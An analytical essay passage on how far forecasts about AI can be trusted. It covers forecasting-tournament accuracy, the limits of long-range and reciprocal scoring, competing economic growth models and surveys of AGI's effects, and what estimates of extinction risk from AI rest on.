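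Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

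The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A high score on such questions may mean only that a person expects the world to stay much as it is, which isn't much help in deciding whether AI will be an exception.

### What a correlation near zero means

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-term risk. Participants who gave higher estimates were about as accurate as those who gave lower ones. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

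In this tournament, superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts on short-range questions, and the most accurate participants didn't lean clearly towards either the higher or the lower estimate of extinction risk. This undercuts a common argument for the lower estimate, that superforecasters deserve more trust about extinction because they have better records.

The tournament's results don't rule out a modest relationship between forecasting skill and views on risk. In a sample of 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.15. Luck in the scores also makes real relationships look weaker. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the tournaments that identified the first superforecasters, estimates that it takes about 100 separate questions to distinguish skill from lucky guesses. This tournament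 has 38 so far, and some of them overlap. If half of the variation in participants' scores is luck, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and views on risk would appear as about 0.14 ($0.2 \times \sqrt{0.5}$), which the tournament couldn't reliably distinguish from zero. The participants were also nearly all good forecasters, and the effect of skill is hard to detect in a group where skill varies little.

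The result also does not show that short-range skill is useless at long range. The institute compared short-range accuracy with opinions about 2100, because nobody yet knows how accurate those opinions are. If one side turns out to be right about AI, its members will have been the better long-range forecasters, whatever their scores in 2025.

The four AI results could still bear indirectly on the extinction forecasts. When the superforecasters had to assume that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction from AI. By their own reasoning, then, anyone who thinks they underestimated the speed of AI progress has a reason to raise their 0.38% estimate. But speed is only part of the disagreement. Someone can correctly predict when an AI will win a mathematics medal and still be badly wrong about whether a much stronger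 AI would kill everybody.

### Why one history can't settle it

Could the extinction forecasts themselves ever show which group was better? Imagine many separate worlds like ours in 2022, each of which goes on to develop AI until 2100. If the superforecasters are right, 99.62% of these worlds survive AI. If the experts are right, 97% do. One surviving world therefore favours the superforecasters by only 0.9962 to 0.97, or 1.027 to 1. To favour them by 20 to 1, a fairly ordinary standard of strong evidence, would take $n$ surviving worlds in a row, where

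$$\left(\frac{0.9962}{0.97}\right)^n = 20, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln 1.027} \approx 112$$

We can observe the outcome only once. If someone starts out thinking the two estimates are equally likely to be right, and humanity survives to 2101, they should then be 50.7% confident in the lower one. Although nobody would be left to use the evidence, extinction would favour the experts' higher estimate by about 8 to 1.

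The two groups also disagree about probabilities far smaller than any on which forecasters have a track record. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the experts' 3% is a risk of about 1 in 2,600 a year and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000. (The risk surely wouldn't be constant, but the scale is about right.) A forecaster can be excellent at telling 60% from 70% and still be unable to tell 1 in 2,600 from 1 in 20,000. The format of the question can also change people's answers enormously. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, but the tournament didn't test for it.

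Short-range forecasters can also usually start from a *base rate*, the frequency of similar events in the past. To forecast whether a president will lose office this year, they can count how many presidents did in earlier years. There is no such record for artificial general intelligence, because no known species has built machines more capable than itself. Forecasters have to choose a comparison, perhaps with past technologies or with what happened to other animals when humans arrived, and their forecasts depend mostly on that choice. Someone skilled at adjusting from an agreed base rate won't necessarily know which comparison to use.

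Errors in a growth rate also compound over time. Cotra's growth rate for effective compute was too low by a factor of about 3, which might seem a reasonable error after one year. After five years at the same rates, the projection would be too low by a factor of more than 200. A forecaster scored only on the first year would get little warning of how large the error would be by the fifth.

### Forecasts over ten years or more

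People have made long-range forecasts for a long time, but Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed past ones for Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it isn't clear whether a chess computer would count. Others were precise, but the data needed to check them conflicted or no longer existed. Few came with probabilities or a simple rule to compare them against, and nobody seems to have gone back to check the results of even the best-known forecasting exercises.

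The research on superforecasters doesn't supply the missing long-range evidence, because most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament series that identified them, covered one to six months. Muehlhauser finds one hopeful sign in the project's data. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at judging whether an event was more likely than not to happen. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate then as they were four months before the close. Their skill may therefore fade fairly slowly, although a year is much shorter than the range of a forecast about 2100.

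The best direct evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run that project and had asked some much longer-range questions decades before. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which would have their borders changed, over 5, 10 and 25 years.

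Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than educated non-specialists did, with an average Brier score (where 0 is perfect) of 0.034 against 0.057. Even at 25 years they scored about 0.05, while forecasting "no change" for every country would have scored 0.12. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists, so their advantage didn't come just from predicting proliferation more often. On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and everyone's error grew about two and a half times as fast as it did on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

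Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the state of the underlying science. Building a nuclear bomb takes known steps, such as enriching uranium, and a specialist can see which countries have taken them. There is no comparable list of steps for a region breaking away from a country. A forecast of how much compute AI companies will have in 2030 therefore looks more like the nuclear questions. A forecast of how a society would use superhuman AI, or how the AI would affect that society, looks more like the border questions and is probably even harder to get right.

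The researchers acknowledge that the study is small. It had 13 forecasters in 1988, only four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a chance, and the period turned out to be fairly calm. The results show that some 25-year forecasts can be informative, which some sceptics had thought impossible, but they don't show that most are.

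In 1997 the forecasters also gave their chances that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Within | Specialists in nuclear proliferation | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists scored better for the first 25 years, since no one used one. That record doesn't help in choosing which group to trust for the rest of the century, because the two groups' long-range forecasts are practically the same.

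The specialists also scored better only because no nuclear war broke out between 1997 and 2007. If one had, their Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73, and they would now look complacent. Even if the true risk of a nuclear attack had been 5% a year, there would be a 28% chance of 25 years passing without one, so such a period doesn't show whether the risk was low or the world was moderately lucky. The same problem applies to anyone who gains a reputation by predicting, correctly so far, that AI won't cause a catastrophe.

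### Scoring forecasters before the outcome is known

When researchers can't wait for the outcome, they can use *reciprocal scoring*, in which organisers split good forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this using the idea of a *Schelling point*, an answer that people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. If forecasters all expect one another to try hard to find the truth, the obvious answer to settle on is their best estimate of it.

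Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can also settle on other answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case they would win the full prize because they agree. But if the others know that at least one of them always does the serious work, and expect that anyone who did it would reach the same answer, 500 million is the only safe answer.

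Reciprocal scoring worked well in an experiment. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast things like COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices for the end of that month. One group could win prizes for being close to the real outcome, a second for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third by lottery. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third's. When the researchers also scored the ranges people gave, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the first group.

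But the panel in that experiment was a good target because the superforecasters' central estimates were more accurate than any other group's. The panel's accuracy on extinction from AI is in doubt.

A little algebra shows what happens when a forecaster disagrees with the panel. In a simplified version of the model in the paper, a forecaster who believes the true value is $b$, and expects the other group to answer $m$, gives a forecast $f$ that balances the two:

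$$f = \frac{\alpha b + \pi m}{\alpha + \pi}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight the forecaster gives to the truth and $\pi$ is the weight they give to the prize. If a forecaster believes the risk is 3%, expects the panel to say 0.4%, and gives the prize four times as much weight as the truth, their best answer is $(3 + 4 \times 0.4)/5$, or 0.92%. A larger prize would move their best answer closer to the panel's.

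Karger and colleagues know about this problem and argue that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias in one another. They also worry that someone with private information will leave it out of their forecast, since the other group doesn't have it. They propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But whoever finds the fact must also persuade enough teammates to shift the median, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament rarely persuaded one another.

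Reciprocal scoring can reward effort, careful reading and a good understanding of how other informed people think. These probably lead to better estimates when forecasters make different mistakes. But reciprocal scoring can't reward someone for being right when the whole panel is wrong. A participant who guessed in 2022 that the superforecasters would give AI a 2.3% chance of a mathematics gold medal by 2025 would have got a perfect reciprocal score for a forecast that was badly wrong.

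For the same reason, one of the tournament's more striking results deserves caution. Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Better judges may see less danger, or these participants may have scored well because their own views were close to the median, since people often assume that others think as they do. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, a mistake they could make whether or not they were right about AI.

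Another approach is to look for earlier events that the two sides agree would matter. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people. The worried ones put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Unlike reciprocal scoring, this method depends on real events, so a panel can't do well just by agreeing with itself. It still relies on people knowing in advance what would change their minds, and then changing them.

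The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, and the answer could help show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Either answer would be evidence about who understood the pace of AI, but only indirect evidence about who was right to fear it.

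## Can models predict what AGI would do to the economy and society?

Predicting what AGI would do to growth, wages and everyday life takes a separate model from predicting when it will arrive. Economists have built several, and their estimates differ even more than the predicted dates do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points.

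### Why the growth estimates differ

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic gains comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, project larger gains. Epoch AI's GATE model and the economist Anton Korinek's AGI scenarios give much higher figures. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments that AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did.

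| Forecaster | Forecast | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity grows 0.07 points a year faster for ten years | AI affects only about 5% of output |
| Penn Wharton | GDP is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 | AI gives the economy one lift, which then fades |
| OECD | Labour productivity grows 0.4 to 1.3 points a year faster for ten years | Adoption is slow and uneven |
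| GATE | Growth could pass 30% a year | More computing power lets AI take over more and more tasks |
| Korinek's AGI scenario | Growth reaches 18% a year | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100, if AI can broadly replace human labour | Investment can multiply AI workers as it multiplies machines |

Acemoglu's model is complicated, but *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, points out that the main result comes from one multiplication:

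$$\text{gain in productivity} = \text{share of GDP from tasks AI affects} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

With a share of 5%, Acemoglu's total gain of 0.71% over ten years implies an average saving of about 14%. The share is small because he expects AI to do well only at "easy" tasks, such as transcribing audio, where anyone can check the result. At "hard" tasks, such as diagnosing a cough, he thinks AI can only learn to copy what people already do. Korinek instead thinks difficulty increases gradually from task to task, and that AI keeps becoming able to do harder ones.

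AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold gap between the two economists' estimates, but that compares Korinek's growth in one year with Acemoglu's gain over ten. The annual figures differ by a factor of more than 200. The estimates also cover different scenarios. Acemoglu (2024) considers only the next decade and improvements to existing technology, and thinks nobody can predict with any confidence what AI will do in 20 or 30 years. His estimate is not a forecast of what AGI would do, although people often quote it as one. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that even for a decade, the estimate leaves out AI's most important effects, such as its effect on research.

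The OECD's economists expect regulation, licensing and legal liability to slow adoption. They also allow for the Baumol effect. As AI makes some things cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on services that AI has improved less, such as health care and education, and those services hold back average growth. Wharton projects that AI will add about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth until 2035, but only about 0.05 points a year over the following four decades.

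*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) makes such assumptions easier to compare by putting three sets of inputs through the same equations. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. In this model, the effect on GDP depends mostly on three numbers.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
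| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| **GDP compared with a world without AI** | **+1.6%** | **+8.3%** | **+32%** |

Each input in the extreme scenario is less than four times its modest value, but the effect on GDP is twenty times as large because the inputs multiply. Someone moderately more optimistic than a colleague about capability, adoption and usefulness will therefore predict far higher growth. The paper doesn't present the scenarios as forecasts or assign them probabilities.

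Wages are even more sensitive to the model's form. In the extreme scenario of *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025), wages for office and professional work end up 11.5% below where they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs end up 34% above. In an earlier AGI scenario from Korinek, who worked on both models, wages fall by about 85%. The newer model stops at 2030 and leaves physical work to people, so displaced office workers can move into physical jobs. In the older one, AI eventually does all the work.

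### The case for explosive growth

At present, investment can buy more machines but not more people to run them, so each extra machine adds less than the last. AI that could replace workers would remove this limit. Companies could spend their profits on more AI workers, which would produce more profit. Some of those AI workers would do research, producing new ideas that everybody can use at once.

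The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* replies that research productivity is falling sharply. A well-known 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that it halves about every 13 years. Whether this prevents explosive growth depends on a fairly simple sum. Suppose that investment multiplies all machines and AI workers by $k$, and that with no new ideas this would multiply output by $k^{\alpha}$. If land, energy or anything else stays scarce, $\alpha$ is less than 1. Bloom's figures imply that the extra research eventually multiplies the stock of useful ideas by about $k^{1/3.1}$, or $k^{0.32}$. The two effects together give

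$$\text{output multiplies by } k^{\alpha + 0.32}$$

If the exponent is above 1, each round of investment more than pays for the next and growth keeps accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu report that this requires $\alpha$ to be above 0.68. Machines and other capital earn about 40% of income today, which suggests that $\alpha$ is about 0.4. That is consistent with the current lack of explosive growth. If AI could do everything that workers do, $\alpha$ might be close to 1.

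So falling research productivity doesn't rule out explosive growth by itself. The foundation objects more broadly that this result requires several "mammoth assumptions", the largest of which is surely that AI could replace nearly all labour. In Korinek and colleagues' model, faster research from AI raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because research still needs physical work. They call this a likely lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

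The GATE model connects computing power, automation and investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that adding bottlenecks to it reduced predicted growth less than they had expected. They still think high confidence in either direction is unwarranted.

### How well AI can stand in for people

Much of the argument about bottlenecks is about the *elasticity of substitution*, written $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose an economy combines AI's work, $A$, with human work, $H$, and gives them equal weight:

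$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $Y = \sqrt{A \times H}$. AI's work $A$, human work $H$ and output $Y$ all start at 1. AI's work then increases while human work stays the same.

| Elasticity | Output if AI's work rises 10% | Output if it doubles | Output if it rises 1,000-fold | People's share of income after the 1,000-fold rise |
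|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +4.8% | 1.33 times | 2 times | 99.9% |
| 1 | +4.9% | 1.41 times | 32 times | 50% |
| 2 | +4.9% | 1.46 times | 266 times | 3% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite amount of AI would only double output, because every product would still need some human work. Workers would also earn nearly all the income, since their work would be scarce. With an elasticity of 2, AI could make up for most of the missing human work, and its owners would get most of the income.

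Farming is a good example of the first case. *On Not Feeling the AGI* quotes the economist Benjamin Jones on an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine. Such machines made corn much cheaper, but people want only so much corn, so the effect on GDP was small. If productivity doubles every year in one product and never improves in another, people end up spending most of their money on the second, and overall growth falls towards zero. *The Great Inflection*, a debate about explosive growth published by Asterisk, gives a historical example of the same point. The American economy kept growing at around 2% a year through electricity, modern chemistry and computers.

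But all those technologies left plenty of work that only people could do. Cunningham argues in *Taking AGI Literally Bananas* (2026) that if human work is still a bottleneck, the economy hasn't reached AGI. Slow adoption wouldn't keep growth modest for long either. Suppose the economy's potential output doubled every year, and businesses closed only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year. After five years, potential output would be 32 times its starting level, and closing 3.5% of the gap would add about as much output as the whole economy produced at the start.

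The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that potential output doubles every year, which is most of what the sceptics deny. The argument also works only for AI that can replace all human labour. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical tasks, and about 38% of American workers are in jobs that Korinek and colleagues class as not directly exposed to AI. AGI in LEAP's sense could still leave a large bottleneck until robots could do physical tasks too.

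### Why present data can't settle it

Economists have tried to measure the elasticity, but their estimates run from below 1 to above 1. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, a value that traces back to a study of three broad groups of occupations. The elasticity is hard to measure partly because it has little effect on output when AI's work rises only slightly. In the table above, a 10% rise in AI's work increases output by almost the same amount whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2. The difference is less than 0.2 percentage points, which a recession or a change in interest rates could easily hide. After a 1,000-fold rise, an elasticity of 2 gives 133 times as much output as an elasticity of 0.5.

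More data from today's economy would be of limited help, because the elasticity could change. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that relationships estimated under one government policy can break down under another, because people change their behaviour. The same problem applies to AI. Today's companies organise their work around people, so replacing them with AI causes trouble and makes AI look like a poor substitute. A company that started with millions of cheap AI workers would organise itself differently. AI could also learn some of the tasks that the formula counts as human, and then human work would no longer limit output in the same way.

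Data on jobs are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Karger and colleagues describe an American study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but the fall wasn't strongly linked to whether employers had adopted AI. Korinek and colleagues think the small overall effects so far could mean either that AI will never matter much to the labour market or that its effects have barely begun. Their scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so even a perfect match with data from 2026 couldn't show which one the economy was following.

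AI Frontiers suggests watching narrower signs. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay holds up, that would support Acemoglu's sharp divide between easy and hard tasks. If hospitals adopt AI quickly, regulation is a weaker barrier than the OECD assumes. If scientific output starts to rise with computing power rather than the number of scientists, explosive growth becomes more plausible. In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged the sceptics ahead "on points", since fewer than 10% of businesses in most American sectors used AI. These signs could help distinguish between the models years before GDP does, though they would still come from an economy without AGI.

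### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026, Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast growth instead of deriving it from equations. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and research organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts they invited finished it, and just two of the economists came from the list of famous economists. Adjusting for the economists' experience and location made little difference to the results.

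Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone had put it to use.

| Scenario | Examples | Economists' average probability | Economists' median growth forecast for 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Robots unload dishwashers in some homes. | 39% | 2.0% |
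| Moderate | AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robotaxis drive anywhere people can. | 47% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does years of research in months or days. | 14% | 3.3% |

They also forecast growth overall, with all their doubts about AI included, and growth if the rapid scenario came true. The medians were:

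| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid | 80% range for 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

For 2025–29, the overall forecast of 2.5% is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that the researchers compared it with, so it is less cautious than it looks. But nobody's median is close to the 18% or 30% in the models of explosive growth.

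Respondents were also less certain about the rapid scenario. The economists' combined forecasts for 2025–29 have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points overall and 2.0 under rapid progress. Their median forecast under rapid progress is that 55% of adults will be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62% now. The researchers attribute roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI. The combined 80% range runs from 45% to 65%, so it includes both a slight rise and an unprecedented fall.

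### Is 3.5% believable?

The US economy last grew by more than 3.5% a year over a whole decade in the 1990s, when people used dial-up internet. It seems odd to expect the same growth from AI and robots that surpass people at most tasks, especially because the survey counted an ability only if AI could use it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

The economists' written reasons included shortages of chips and power, an ageing population, trade wars, and the decades businesses took to make good use of electricity and computers. Some thought unrest, or millions of people leaving work, could reduce GDP. AI that only matches the cost of human workers also isn't enough for a boom, because a company saves nothing by replacing a worker with equally expensive AI. The gains come when the AI becomes cheaper or companies can get far more of it.

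These are decent reasons to expect modest growth in the first few years. They are weaker for the late 2040s, at least 15 years after AI reaches this level, because businesses should have adapted and built more power stations by then. Many respondents may not have fully accepted the scenario. Those who departed from it usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, so some of the "rapid" forecasts probably describe a world where people still do most physical work. The researchers also suspect that respondents relied too much on past growth, which the survey displayed prominently. A central estimate of 3.5% looks too low for the scenario as written.

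Another criticism is that respondents had to divide their probability among three scenarios, with no option for AI that hardly improves on 2025. Anyone who expected that had to choose "slow", as did people who expected robots to unload dishwashers. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so it could mean AI slightly better than people or vastly better, with very different effects on growth. Karger and colleagues asked only which scenario fitted best, and they admit that two people could choose the same one and imagine different things.

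### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

In 2025 Cunningham had argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' growth forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean) into four parts. For 2025–29 the result was:

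| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

On these figures, disagreement about effects matters about fifty times as much as disagreement about capabilities. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) calls the study the best set of estimates for now and highlights a line that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about capabilities. But nearly all of that 5.2% comes from individual economists' own uncertainty, not from disagreement among them.

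The result is partly built into the forecasts. If rapid progress has probability $p$ and would raise growth by $\Delta$ percentage points, doubt about whether it will happen contributes a variance of $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. The economists' average probability was 14%, and they expected a rise of about one point, which gives

$$0.14 \times 0.86 \times 1^2 \approx 0.12$$

The total variance is about 2.2, so this is roughly 5% of it. If the economists had expected rapid progress to add ten points to growth, the same doubt would have contributed 12 and outweighed everything else. Capabilities explain little of the variance because these economists think even superb AI would change growth only slightly. This result describes their opinions and doesn't show that capabilities matter little to the economy.

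The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave ranges only for the rapid scenario and overall. If one economist expects slow progress and another moderate progress, the calculation can therefore count their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The researchers' conclusion is probably right for this group, but the fifty-to-one ratio overstates it.

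A small pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern. METR reports that eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, while ten superforecasters gave 8%. When told to assume that AI had beaten human researchers on month-long projects, the groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. But they still disagreed widely about whether such an acceleration would lead to extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. Before they were asked to assume anything, the superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for every event and the other group's were above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. With only 18 participants, these medians could easily change with a different sample, but better evidence about AI's capabilities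 may not bring people much closer to agreement about its effects on society.

### Effects without a unit

Unlike growth and employment, AI's overall importance has no official statistic, so LEAP uses a ten-point scale from the forecaster Nate Silver. Electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, in spring 2026 the experts gave AI an average 35% chance of ranking at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. Superforecasters gave nearly the same figures. Both groups therefore think there is about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040.

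Nobody can say whether that is compatible with growth of 2.5%, although the two sound hard to reconcile. American growth stayed near 2% while electricity spread, and agriculture took thousands of years to change how most people lived. The scale has no unit, so a rating can't be converted into growth, jobs or anything else a statistician could check in 2040. Even averaging the ratings assumes that the step from 7 to 8 is as large as the step from 9 to 10. The ratings are useful mainly for showing, as they did between 2025 and 2026, whether the same people have become more impressed by AI.

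Questions about people's lives are even vaguer. In the LEAP survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, but 68.4% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study forecast that under rapid progress, Americans would be richer by 2050 but rate their lives at 6.5 out of 10, slightly below the 6.72 of 2024, a decline that GDP would not measure.

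*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that AGI could widen this gap. A digital service that costs almost nothing adds little to GDP, even if it does people enormous good. AI could also be very good at satisfying desires that it had helped to create. Ruan proposes measuring how far people are able to flourish, but deliberately leaves the formula for later, so forecasters don't yet have a number to predict. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, some of the respondents who expected the fastest growth thought that American GDP might no longer be a relevant measure, or that the United States might no longer exist.

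### The argument from history

Some scholars doubt that anyone can forecast technology this far ahead. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society mostly disagree about history and philosophy, not technical facts. They may differ on whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress speeds up, stays steady or stalls. Fisher and Severini argue that science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions.

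Their best examples are old forecasts. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and turned this into a general law of acceleration. He applied the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued more carefully that each technology eventually levels off but a better one replaces it, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He extended the pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

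Sceptics have made the opposite mistake. The physicist Theodore Modis, a long-time critic of Kurzweil, believes that almost all growth follows an S-curve and levels off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92% and still rising. Adams, Kurzweil and Modis all chose a curve first and then found it in the data, much as *AI 2027*'s modellers did with time horizons.

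Polls of experts don't necessarily avoid the problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning in *Superintelligence* (2014) and relied on surveys instead. But about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised, and many may already have held views like Kurzweil's. Fisher and Severini think the survey hid the assumption and made it look scientific.

This is a strong argument against laws of history, but it applies less well to the economic models. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario requires AI to improve and spread quickly for about four years, rather than exponential progress forever. Some questions that look philosophical can also be tested. Fisher and Severini support the sceptical case by citing Acemoglu's view that AI trained on human work will only copy it, but AI has since proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove.

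Whether progress speeds up or stalls is partly testable too. Fisher and Severini describe it as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, which is close to asking whether the exponent $\alpha + 0.32$ is above 1. Researchers can estimate the 0.32 from past research, but they can't measure $\alpha$ for an economy where AI does most of the work until such an economy exists. Anyone who expects growth to stay near 2% because it has for more than a century is also implicitly guessing $\alpha$.

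## What does a probability of extinction or catastrophe from AI rest on?

Estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, often called "p(doom)" in the field, run from far below 1% to well above 50%. People use the term for the chance of either extinction or *existential catastrophe*, which means anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential and could include people surviving under the permanent control of machines. Estimates also depend heavily on who gives them. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a median of 70% among 89 people who attended a talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their question also covered severe disempowerment and assumed that nobody would restrain AI development,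 and people who attend a talk on that book aren't a random sample.

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that governments should set all such probabilities aside. They start from the principle that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't one unless the forecaster can explain it. A forecaster could justify a probability with past frequencies, a tested theory or a good record of judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can justify a probability of existential risk from AI.

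### No past cases and no tested theory

Forecasters have no base rate for extinction or catastrophe from AI. A car insurer, by contrast, can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the choice of who counts as similar might change the estimate by only 20% or so. AI forecasters have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps anyone judge whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the most uncertain questions.

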